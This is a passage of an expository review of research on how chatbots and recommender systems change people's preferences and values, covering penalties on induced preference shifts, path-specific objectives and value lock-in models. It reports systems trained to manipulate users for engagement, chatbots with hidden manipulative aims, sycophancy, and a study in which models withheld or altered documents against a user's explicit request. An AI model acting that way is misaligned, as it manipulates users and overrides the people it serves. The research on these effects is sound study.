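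*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed loneliness and dependence in the same 981 people. The differences between groups were tiny. For example, people who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier on a 1-to-4 scale than those who talked about anything they liked, and 0.06 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot on a 1-to-5 scale. So the group that moved furthest towards confiding in AI was not the most dependent on it.

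Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study. But they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks with a control group that played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one week and after two, contrary to what critics of companion chatbots would expect.

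The evidence for longer periods is only observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the many who dropped out, but without random assignment, they couldn't rule out that people whose social lives were already getting worse turned to chatbots for company.

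### Experiments with recommendation feeds

Recommender systems should offer the most direct test of the theory, because companies have trained them on real users' clicks for years. In *Short-term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like website that showed real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they made the recommendations either politically balanced or strongly slanted. Even strongly slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy views. But the exposure was brief, so the result counts against the idea that a few slanted videos radicalise most people, not against slow change over months.

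In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. More than 40,000 people took part. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly.

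A trial on X, formerly Twitter, had a different result. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made people more active and shifted some of their views in a conservative direction, including which policy issues they thought most important. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people with the ranked feed had begun to follow conservative activists and kept seeing their posts after the switch.

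A person's view of which problems the government should deal with first is closer to a value than her belief about a single fact is. Inglehart used a similar question to separate materialists from postmaterialists. But a person may also rank crime higher because her feed has convinced her that there is more of it. X's ranking did change people's views, but the trial doesn't show that the algorithm promoted those posts because changing people's views made them more active. It may have promoted whatever got a reaction and changed views as a side effect.

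### Which links are missing?

The evidence for the first two claims comes from different systems. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot learned to manipulate users through training, but those users were simulated. In the trials with real people, the researchers made the chatbots flattering or warm by instructing them or adjusting the model. These trials show how such chatbots affect people, but they did not test whether a system would learn to change its users because the change improved its ratings. The GPT-4o update comes closest to connecting the two kinds of evidence, but OpenAI published no measurements of its effect on users.

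The third claim has the least support. *Constructive Alignment* divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. The chatbot studies mostly measured moods, beliefs, intentions, and preferences about whom to talk to. None of the results above comes from asking people, before and after months of use, how much they care about things like their health, family or independence.

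Even a clear change in answers to such questions would need a further check. In experiments like Shi and colleagues', for instance, researchers could show some people accurate evidence of how supportive AI conversations are, without letting them talk to an AI. If these people then chose AI as often as those who had used it, new beliefs alone could explain the shift.

Another gap is that the randomised chatbot trials lasted only three or four weeks, while soothing Alice might take a year. A direct test would randomly assign people either to a chatbot that continues to train on their ratings or to one that stays the same. Researchers would track what both groups care about for a year or more, then give everyone the same chatbot and see whether any difference remained. Williams and colleagues considered training on real users' feedback, but thought it would be very costly and might be unethical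 in the situations they studied. A safer version could study low-stakes tastes, such as those in music or recipes. Companies already do part of this when they try an update on a random group of users. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI looked at whether those users liked the model and how they used it, but didn't report whether it had changed them.

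## Can a system predict and limit its influence on people's values?

When a company tests an update on its users, it learns how the update changes them only after the change has happened. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed estimating the change beforehand. Designers would use past records to learn how people's preferences respond to recommendations, then test a new recommender on simulated people. During training, they would penalise it for causing changes that differ from ones they consider safe. The study predates the DR-MDP by two years, and all its users were simulated.

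### Forecasting Alice's preferences

Suppose the developers of a video app want to know how a new recommender would affect Alice. The app's records show which videos it offered and which she picked, but not what she wanted. The study treats her preferences as part of a hidden state that changes after each menu of videos. This resembles the hidden Markov model that tracked her taste for fries, except that the menus now affect how the state changes.

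Nobody knows the rule by which real people's hidden states change, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate it. The network reads Alice's history and gives a probability for each preference she might have next. A version of the Boltzmann rule then predicts her next choice:

chance that she picks a video = sum over preferences of (chance that she has the preference × chance that someone with it picks the video)

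Training adjusts the network until these predictions match what people picked. The researchers have to supply the choice rule. They argue that without an assumption like this, it would be too hard to work out both what people want and how their wants change.

In each simulated run, the new recommender offers Alice a menu, the model chooses a video on her behalf, and the program adds the menu and the choice to her history, then repeats the process. The forecast is the average of many runs. Another version first estimates what Alice liked when she joined the app, then simulates how her preferences would have developed with a different recommender from the start.

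### Safe shifts

In the study, a "safe shift" is a change in preferences that the designers trust not to be a serious problem. In the first of the two safe shifts it uses, Alice keeps her initial preferences. In the second, her preferences change as they would if the recommender chose videos at random. The random recommender stands in for an ideal in which Alice could see and consider everything in the library without anyone steering her.

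The penalty compares two ratings of the videos she picks. Say that after months of eating-contest videos she rates one at 8, but would have rated it at 2 if the recommendations had been random. The difference of 6 counts against the recommender. With both safe shifts included, the objective in the experiments amounts to adding up three ratings of each video, with equal weight:

rating by her actual preferences + rating by her initial preferences + rating by her preferences under random recommendations

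This measure detects a change in Alice's values only if it affects how she rates the videos she picks. If a recommender made her lose interest in the news while showing her cooking videos that every version of her enjoys, there would be no penalty.

### What happened in the simulations

The simulated users followed a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people gradually adopt preferences that let them enjoy what they expect to be offered. The researchers generated 10,000 records of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them to train the user model.

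They also gave the recommender an incentive to manipulate users, because users with certain tastes chose more predictably and were therefore easier to satisfy. Under random recommendations, most users drifted towards tastes close to their own that made their choices mildly predictable. A recommender trained with a long horizon moved them to more distant tastes, where their choices were most predictable. A short-sighted recommender did this too, but less strongly.

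| Recommender | Engagement (rated by actual preferences) | Rated by initial preferences | Rated by preferences under random recommendations | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but users would have rated what they watched at about zero by their initial preferences. The penalty brought the long-horizon system much closer to both safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than without the penalty, which a company might find too much.

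The penalised system was trained to maximise the combined score, so the rise in that score from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked. It doesn't show that users would be better off, which depends on whether the safe shifts are a good standard.

The researchers trained these systems directly on the simulated users and calculated the penalty from the true rules for how those users changed. A company would have only a learned model of its users. When the researchers trained the long-horizon systems on such a model instead, the penalised system still had a true score of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one.

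The learned model was less reliable for evaluating systems. It estimated the penalised system's score at 15.15, close to the true score, but it put the unpenalised system, where a warning was most needed, at 7.17, more than twice its true score. It still ranked the two correctly. A moderately wrong choice rule made the model's predictions only slightly worse, but a more inaccurate rule did more harm. Designers could notice such an error because it also made the predictions of users' choices less accurate.

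### Giving no credit for changed preferences

The penalty requires designers to say which changes are safe. Another approach is to stop a system from gaining anything by changing people. *Agent Incentives* (2021) analyses this with a causal influence diagram, which shows what a system decides, what it is scored on, and what affects what. For a video app, a small diagram would have three parts:

- a square for the system's decision, which is the video it shows Alice
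- a circle for Alice's interests after she watches it
- a diamond for what the system is scored on, which is her clicks.

One arrow runs from the square to the diamond, because the choice of video affects Alice's clicks directly. Another path runs from the square through the circle to the diamond, because the video can change her interests, which then affect her clicks. A system can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path from the decision to the score, as Alice's interests do here. If the designers instead score the system on the clicks that a model predicts from her original interests, the arrow from the circle to the diamond disappears, which removes the incentive to control her interests. Everitt and colleagues add that a diagram can prove only that an incentive is absent, because an arrow means that one thing may affect another, and the actual effect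 may be zero.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extended this idea to long sequences of decisions. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences are their main example. A path-specific objective scores an action only by its effects along paths that avoid the delicate part.

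Suppose the app shows Alice ten videos a day for two days. At first, she clicks on five out of ten cooking videos and four out of ten eating-contest videos. A day of contest videos increases her interest in them, so that she then clicks on nine out of ten. Cooking videos don't change her interests.

| Plan | Clicks on day 1 | Clicks on day 2 | Total clicks | Total credited if her interests had stayed the same |
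|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking on both days | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Contests on both days | 4 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

An ordinary system shows the contests because they get 13 clicks. A path-specific system isn't rewarded for the five extra clicks that come from changing her, so it shows cooking.

Such a system can still respond to changes it wasn't trying to cause. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so it goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, if Alice's friends got her interested in eating contests, the app could show her more of them.

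This approach covers several earlier proposals, including the counterfactual reward learning described above, where the delicate part is the reward function. *MONA* (2025) applies the same diagram test to short horizons and proves that its one-step training gives a system no incentive to control later states.

The score is hard to calculate, however, because designers need to know what would happen if Alice watched the contests but her interests developed as though she hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, designers can't learn this from experiments alone. Designers have to simulate it, so this method also needs a good model of the user.

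### Influence without an incentive

Now suppose Alice initially clicks on six out of ten contest videos. Judged by her original interests, two days of contests score 12 and two days of cooking score 10, so the path-specific system shows her contests. This still raises her interest in them to nine out of ten, even though the increase adds nothing to the system's score.

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific training in a version of the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Path-specific training slowed but did not stop the drift in users' interests, and it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. In this simulation, exposure always increased interest, so accurate recommendations strengthened users' existing interests,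 and even a completely random recommender caused some drift.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to be harmed by side effects. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hear arguments from many sides. But they note that if the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises them, a system designed only to interest them will radicalise them. Armstrong and Gorman raised this problem in *Counterfactual control incentives*, where they noted that a system may influence people systematically whenever their opinions are statistically related to what it is scored on.

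Scoring predicted clicks can also restore the incentive to influence users. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that designers usually build the user model from past clicks. If recommendations change how people react, a model fitted to those reactions will predict different clicks, so the influence still affects the score. Designers could restrict the training data to prevent this, but a commenter on *counterfactual control incentives* warned that less data could make recommendations much worse, for users as well as for profits.

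### What should the comparison be?

Both approaches compare a system's effect on Alice with what would have happened otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set this baseline. The designer can assume that Alice's preferences stay as they are, assume a rule for how they usually develop, or simulate how they would develop under some trusted policy. They consider the simulation the most principled, although it did only slightly better than the other two in their test with a recommender system.

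Recommending videos at random is a convenient policy, but it isn't neutral. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when they are random. What a random recommender shows also depends on the library. If 90% of the app's food videos are about fast food, most of the food videos the "natural" Alice has watched are about fast food. Varied experience can also help people discover their tastes, as Della Lena and colleagues' theory predicts, so Alice might learn more about herself from random videos than she would without the app.

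*Constructive Alignment* limits how far preferences may move from the baseline, both at any one time and in total. But its formula compares averages. Suppose Alice's concern for her health would stay at 0.5 under the baseline, while the system has an even chance of pushing it to 0 or to 1. The average would still be 0.5, so the measured influence would be zero.

Deliberative polls offer a different kind of baseline. In these polls, a random sample of citizens gives its views on some policies, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) suggest judging an AI system by whether it changes people's views in ways similar to a deliberative poll. Like Ammann's test of legitimate change, this standard is about how people's views change, so people can apply it without agreeing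 on the right policy.

They tested it on 4,088 Americans and six language models, using 65 proposals from earlier polls. Most participants discussed a policy topic with a chatbot, while a control group discussed travel. On average, the policy conversations moved views in directions similar to the polls, and the travel conversations did not. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on average, and the chatbots did not narrow it.

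This is useful evidence from real people, but it concerns policy views after one short conversation. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that a chatbot could produce the same changes by quite different means, and they don't recommend training systems to match the polls. For Alice, a similar baseline might be how people's attitudes to food change after a weekend with dietitians, cooks and people who eat differently, though someone would have to run such a weekend first to find out.

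### Predicting changes in real people

Nobody appears to have tested the 2022 penalty on real users. Recent studies have instead examined whether language models can stand in for people. *SimUSER* (2025) simulated 50 film viewers and offered them only action and horror. The simulated viewers came to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This matches a known effect of repeated exposure, but it doesn't show that the model reproduces the size or speed of that effect accurately. The paper calls for more validation.

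*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' predictions with real changes in people's beliefs. The 1,035 participants asked a chatbot for everyday advice and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, such as encouraging dependence or selling something. Four language models read each conversation and predicted the person's final rating.

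The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Typical errors were 20 to 22 points, while the real changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so the models did little better than guessing the average change for everyone. Some models overestimated how much people would change and others underestimated it. Giving the models each person's age, personality and other details didn't consistently help. The models also had access to the actual conversation, an advantage a designer wouldn't have before release.

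Existing tools for detecting manipulation predicted poorly how much people changed. Of nine measures that Shen and colleagues tried, only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to the amount of change, and only weakly (0.14). A manipulative conversation may not change someone's mind, and detectors may miss a subtle one that does.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of 391 people who read short messages on three topics, including weight-loss drugs. Newer models may do better, but these tests measured only beliefs, and only within a single session. To limit how much Alice's concern for her health changes, an app would need to predict changes in her values over months.

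### Changes that people welcome

Even with a perfect forecast, a penalty wouldn't separate good changes from bad ones. Suppose the app introduces Alice to vegetable cooking, and she comes to love it. She now rates these videos at 8, but would have rated them at 2 when she joined and at 3 after random recommendations. The three ratings add up to 13. Familiar videos that she would rate at 5 in all three cases total 15, so the penalised system keeps recommending those. As with Diana and Bob, a change she would deeply regret could produce the same numbers.

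Carroll and colleagues accept that the penalty will also discourage some harmless changes, because their list of safe shifts is incomplete by design. That seems reasonable for a video feed whose users never asked it to change them, but not for a language course or a programme for quitting smoking. Alice could instead choose the baseline herself by telling the app that she wants to learn to enjoy vegetables. The app could then compare her progress with that of people in a good cooking class, and still treat an unexpected loss of interest in her friends as a warning.

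Shen and colleagues' results suggest that such influence is hard to predict in practice. All four models predicted changes in belief worst, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, when a chatbot used personal details to pursue a helpful aim, much as a good tutor does.

### Who would accept less engagement?

A company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to reject any limit that reduces it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates from Netflix data that random recommendations would cut engagement by 16%. A penalised system might lose less engagement, because it would only have to take account of how people would have developed under random recommendations, not actually show them. But nobody has measured that loss on a real service.

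An intervention meant to help users can also have the opposite effect when a recommender keeps learning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by promoting videos, between one and five in the morning, in which celebrities told viewers to get some sleep. In a randomised experiment, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

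Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders revealed their interest, and the system then recommended more celebrity content. A platform that showed people random videos to measure a baseline could change its later recommendations in the same way, unless it kept their responses out of the recommender's training. Luo and colleagues also suggest that companies could run such campaigns to discover what else their users like.

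The company would also decide how much weight the penalty gets, and could set that weight to zero. An outside auditor could in principle make the 2022 study's forecast, which needs only records of what people saw and what they picked, but the company holds those records.

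## What happens when many people's values and AI models adapt to each other?

When a company updates its AI assistant, the change reaches millions of people at once. Those people influence each other, shape the institutions they live under, and write text that later models learn from. A model of one person and one machine leaves this out. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a simple mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant.

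### An assistant that remembers who you were

In this model, a set of numbers represents a person's values, such as how much Alice cares about her health. A second set represents the values that would best suit her current surroundings. If a cheap new medicine made diet less important, for example, the level of concern for diet that suited her surroundings would fall. At each step, Alice's values move a little towards the values that suit her surroundings, her neighbours' values and her assistant's estimate of her values, with some random variation. The assistant's estimate is a moving average of the values she has held so far.

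For one user without neighbours or random variation, two equations describe the process:

change in V per step = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M per step = λ(V − M)

V stands for Alice's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that best fit her surroundings. The weight w is how quickly she adapts to her surroundings, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her values towards M, and λ is how quickly it updates M.

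Suppose E rises steadily by v per step. Eventually V and M rise at the same speed, but both trail behind. The assistant keeps up with Alice only if λ(V − M) = v, so it stays v/λ behind her and pulls her back by αv/λ at every step. Her surroundings have to overcome this pull and still move her forward by v, so w(E − V) = v + αv/λ. Her lag is therefore

E − V = (α + λ)/(λw) × v

The table uses λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002. Its last column comes from the same two equations, but for a single sudden change in the surroundings.

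| Strength of the assistant's pull (α) | Lag behind steady change | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 66 |

Alice would have little reason to suspect her assistant, because under steady change it stays only 0.02 behind her, however strongly it pulls on her values. In the model, people stop using an assistant when its estimate of their values is wrong, but a gap of 0.02 leaves usage at 99.8%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because the user and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind.

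At α = 0.4, updating faster by raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces the lag from 0.20 to 0.08. But with any positive α, Alice still lags further behind than she would with no pull.

The formula assumes that the surroundings keep moving in one direction, but in most of the simulations they took small random steps, which partly cancel out. With random steps of the same size, the two equations give a typical gap of about 0.006 without the assistant's pull and 0.014 at α = 0.4, so the pull roughly doubles the gap instead of multiplying it by five.

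### Shocks, flattery and neighbours

The researchers simulated 1,000 people and suddenly shifted the best-fitting values by 0.8. People took longer to recover when the assistants' pull was stronger. Recovery times rose steeply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

In a smaller simulation with a shift of 1.5, people recovered quickly at α = 0.1 but seemed trapped at α = 0.5. However, Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away in their basic model. At the default settings with α = 0.5, closing half the gap would take about 80 steps, and more than a third of it would remain when the simulation ended, 120 steps after the shock. Their "value lock-in" is therefore a slow recovery, or a permanent lag if the surroundings keep changing.

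They represent sycophancy as an assistant hiding how outdated its picture of the user's values is. For example, a gap of 0.5 would reduce usage to 29% without flattery, but if flattery hides 80% of the penalty, usage stays at 78%. Alice then delegates more tasks to an assistant that carries them out according to her old values. But usage doesn't affect α in this model, so flattery doesn't change her values, and the pull on them would be the same even if she stopped using the assistant. A more realistic model would make the pull depend on use.

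When people live in the same conditions, social ties can't make the population as a whole adapt faster, but they help average out individuals' random errors. When conditions differ, strong ties draw everyone towards a compromise that may suit nobody. Suppose the best values are +1 for one group and −1 for another, and each person has one neighbour, from the other group. If neighbours and surroundings pull equally hard, the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33. The assistants don't affect this result, because once people's values stop changing, each assistant's estimate of them catches up and its pull disappears.

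That is no longer true if developers also build their own fixed values into every assistant. Suppose those values are at 0, α is 0.1, and each assistant gives them as much weight as its user's values. Even without social ties, the two groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. With social ties as well, they settle at +0.25 and −0.25.

Institutions can slow social change further. In one extension, the surroundings also move towards the population's average values, as laws might follow public opinion. If institutions and people respond to each other at the same rate (0.05), society changes at half its natural speed without the assistants' pull, and at a sixth of that natural speed when α = 0.4. The researchers call this double stagnation.

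### How much of the lock-in is assumed?

People fall behind in this model because its equations assume that the assistant pulls them towards their past. The model's contribution is to show how the size of the lag depends on the assistant's strength and speed. It doesn't establish whether real assistants pull people this way, and nobody has measured α, λ or w, or worked out how long a "step" would be in real life.

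Single conversations show some evidence of such a pull. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) had six language models discuss a staffing decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the earlier discussion. The models withheld it in 73 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 always delivered it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of 45 runs. Of the 197 documents the models delivered, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology. When five of the models received the same requests without any history, they always complied.

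Yang also used a scripted assistant to test how people respond. Sixty participants decided to withdraw from an investment and asked for a cancellation letter, but the assistant wrote one that only suspended the investment. Forty-five of them sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. An assistant that acts on what someone used to want can thus change what they do. These were short exchanges about one decision, so they don't show that anyone's values changed. By contrast, the flattering chatbots in the earlier trials tended to endorse whatever the user currently thought.

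Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", which can also mislead. They acknowledge in a footnote that the usage is unusual and that α could be seen as a kind of influence. An assistant that understood Alice perfectly and did exactly as she asked, without affecting her values, would have an α of 0. Their proof that a higher α always does harm therefore concerns influence towards an outdated picture, and it gives no reason to make assistants less faithful to their users.

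Tomašev and colleagues also assume that people do better the closer their values are to those that fit their surroundings. By this measure, the permanent lag at α = 0.4 has a fairly small effect, lowering the score from 99% of its maximum to 91%. But someone who kept their belief in equal rights while their society abandoned it would also score lower. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that holding on to older values may protect people from some harmful changes.

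Their proposed remedy depends on the same assumption. The assistant would reduce its influence whenever Alice's values were far from the best-fitting ones, and restore it once they were close. It would also have to update its model of her values faster, or the outdated model would start to push her back toward her old values. This worked well in a simulation, but the simulated assistant had access to the best-fitting values. A real assistant would need some other sign that Alice's values were far from them, and a mistaken sign could lead it to abandon values she had good reason to keep.

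### When recommendations set the direction

A recommender can pull people towards something other than their past. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) represent Alice's tastes and each video as arrows of length 1. Her rating of a video is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After watching a video she likes, her arrow turns towards it, and after one she dislikes, it turns away:

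new tastes ∝ old tastes + η × rating × video

where η is how impressionable she is. Suppose she rates cooking videos at 0.5 and η is 0.1. If the app shows her nothing else, her rating rises to 0.83 after ten videos and 0.97 after twenty.

The app can therefore get high ratings by repeating almost any video Alice likes even slightly, because her tastes shift towards it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total rating the app loses by repeating one such video, compared with the best possible, stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, so an app that maximises ratings has little need to find out what Alice likes best. If it shows each person the available video closest to their tastes, people who start with somewhat different tastes but are shown the same video all end up with tastes that match it. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse.

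As an alternative, they propose rewarding the app for keeping a user's tastes where they began. Showing her the video closest to those tastes fails, because her tastes still drift towards it. Choosing at random from a suitable mix works better, since videos that pull her tastes in different directions can balance out. If Alice's tastes lie halfway between cooking and gardening, for example, the app can show her videos of both. The method is guaranteed to work only if the library is varied enough and the user becomes less impressionable over time. The app must also know her original tastes, but it has to show her videos to learn what they are, and this changes her tastes.

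Keeping tastes fixed also risks the individual lock-in described earlier. Dean and Morgenstern leave open what to do about people whose preferences would have changed without any recommendations.

Their app changes people's tastes, while the assistants in the DeepMind model hold people's values back, because the two models assume different rules for how people change. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) simulated three psychological effects, including growing to like what is familiar and getting used to what one enjoys. The effects produced distinct patterns of change, so a designer who assumes the wrong effect could make a recommender worse while trying to protect its users.

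*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who partly adopt the style of the AI they write with. A single shared AI can draw all of them towards one style, while personalised AIs can preserve their differences. The analysis is about style, but the same reasoning applies to any trait people pick up from their assistants.

### Does a shared chatbot narrow what people think?

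*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a shared model that learns from the people it advises. It defines lock-in as a state in which some ideas, values or beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

In their mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes their own noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which has combined everybody's estimates. The trouble is double counting. If Alice tells the AI that fries are harmless, its next answer partly reflects her opinion, but she treats that answer as independent confirmation. She becomes more confident, the AI learns from her increased confidence, and the cycle repeats. The group settles on a false answer if

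number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

Here, a trust of 1 means taking someone's stated confidence at face value. With 100 people, the threshold is passed when both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1. Below the threshold, the group finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so the threshold may be harder to pass with millions of users than it looks. The result assumes that the question has a true answer, so it applies to whether fries harm Alice but not directly to how much she should care.

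They then simulated 100 people with a small language model, using four debates from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for the young. After repeatedly consulting an "authority" that summarised their own views, the simulated people converged near one end of the range of opinion in every debate. However, the simulated people had instructions to trust the authority and received no new outside evidence.

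Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. On their main measure, variety fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend bent downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant.

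A sudden bend is harder to explain by slow changes in who uses the site. But the bend doesn't show that the new version had absorbed users' views and was repeating them, because an update could also change which tasks people find the chatbot useful for. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. Variety in what people type is also an indirect measure of what they believe or value, since someone can stop asking a chatbot about religion without becoming less religious.

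Other studies don't show a general narrowing. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that light and moderate WildChat users tried a wider range of uses over time, and heavy users' range didn't change significantly. But users of Bing Copilot, another chatbot, narrowed their range by about 10–30%. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found that the vocabulary of papers at a major computing conference became more varied after language models arrived, although the papers also shared more stock phrases.

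*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured people's values directly. The spread in value profiles eventually fell by 7.6–22.4% among people who had talked to a chatbot and rose by 11.5% in a comparison group. The chatbot group's profiles differed less in magnitude but did not become more similar.

Chatbot companies could test the feedback loop with the randomised trial suggested earlier, in which only one group's chatbot keeps learning from its users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To test for lock-in as well as lost variety, researchers would also need to give both groups good evidence against a shared belief and see whether people in one group found it harder to change their minds.
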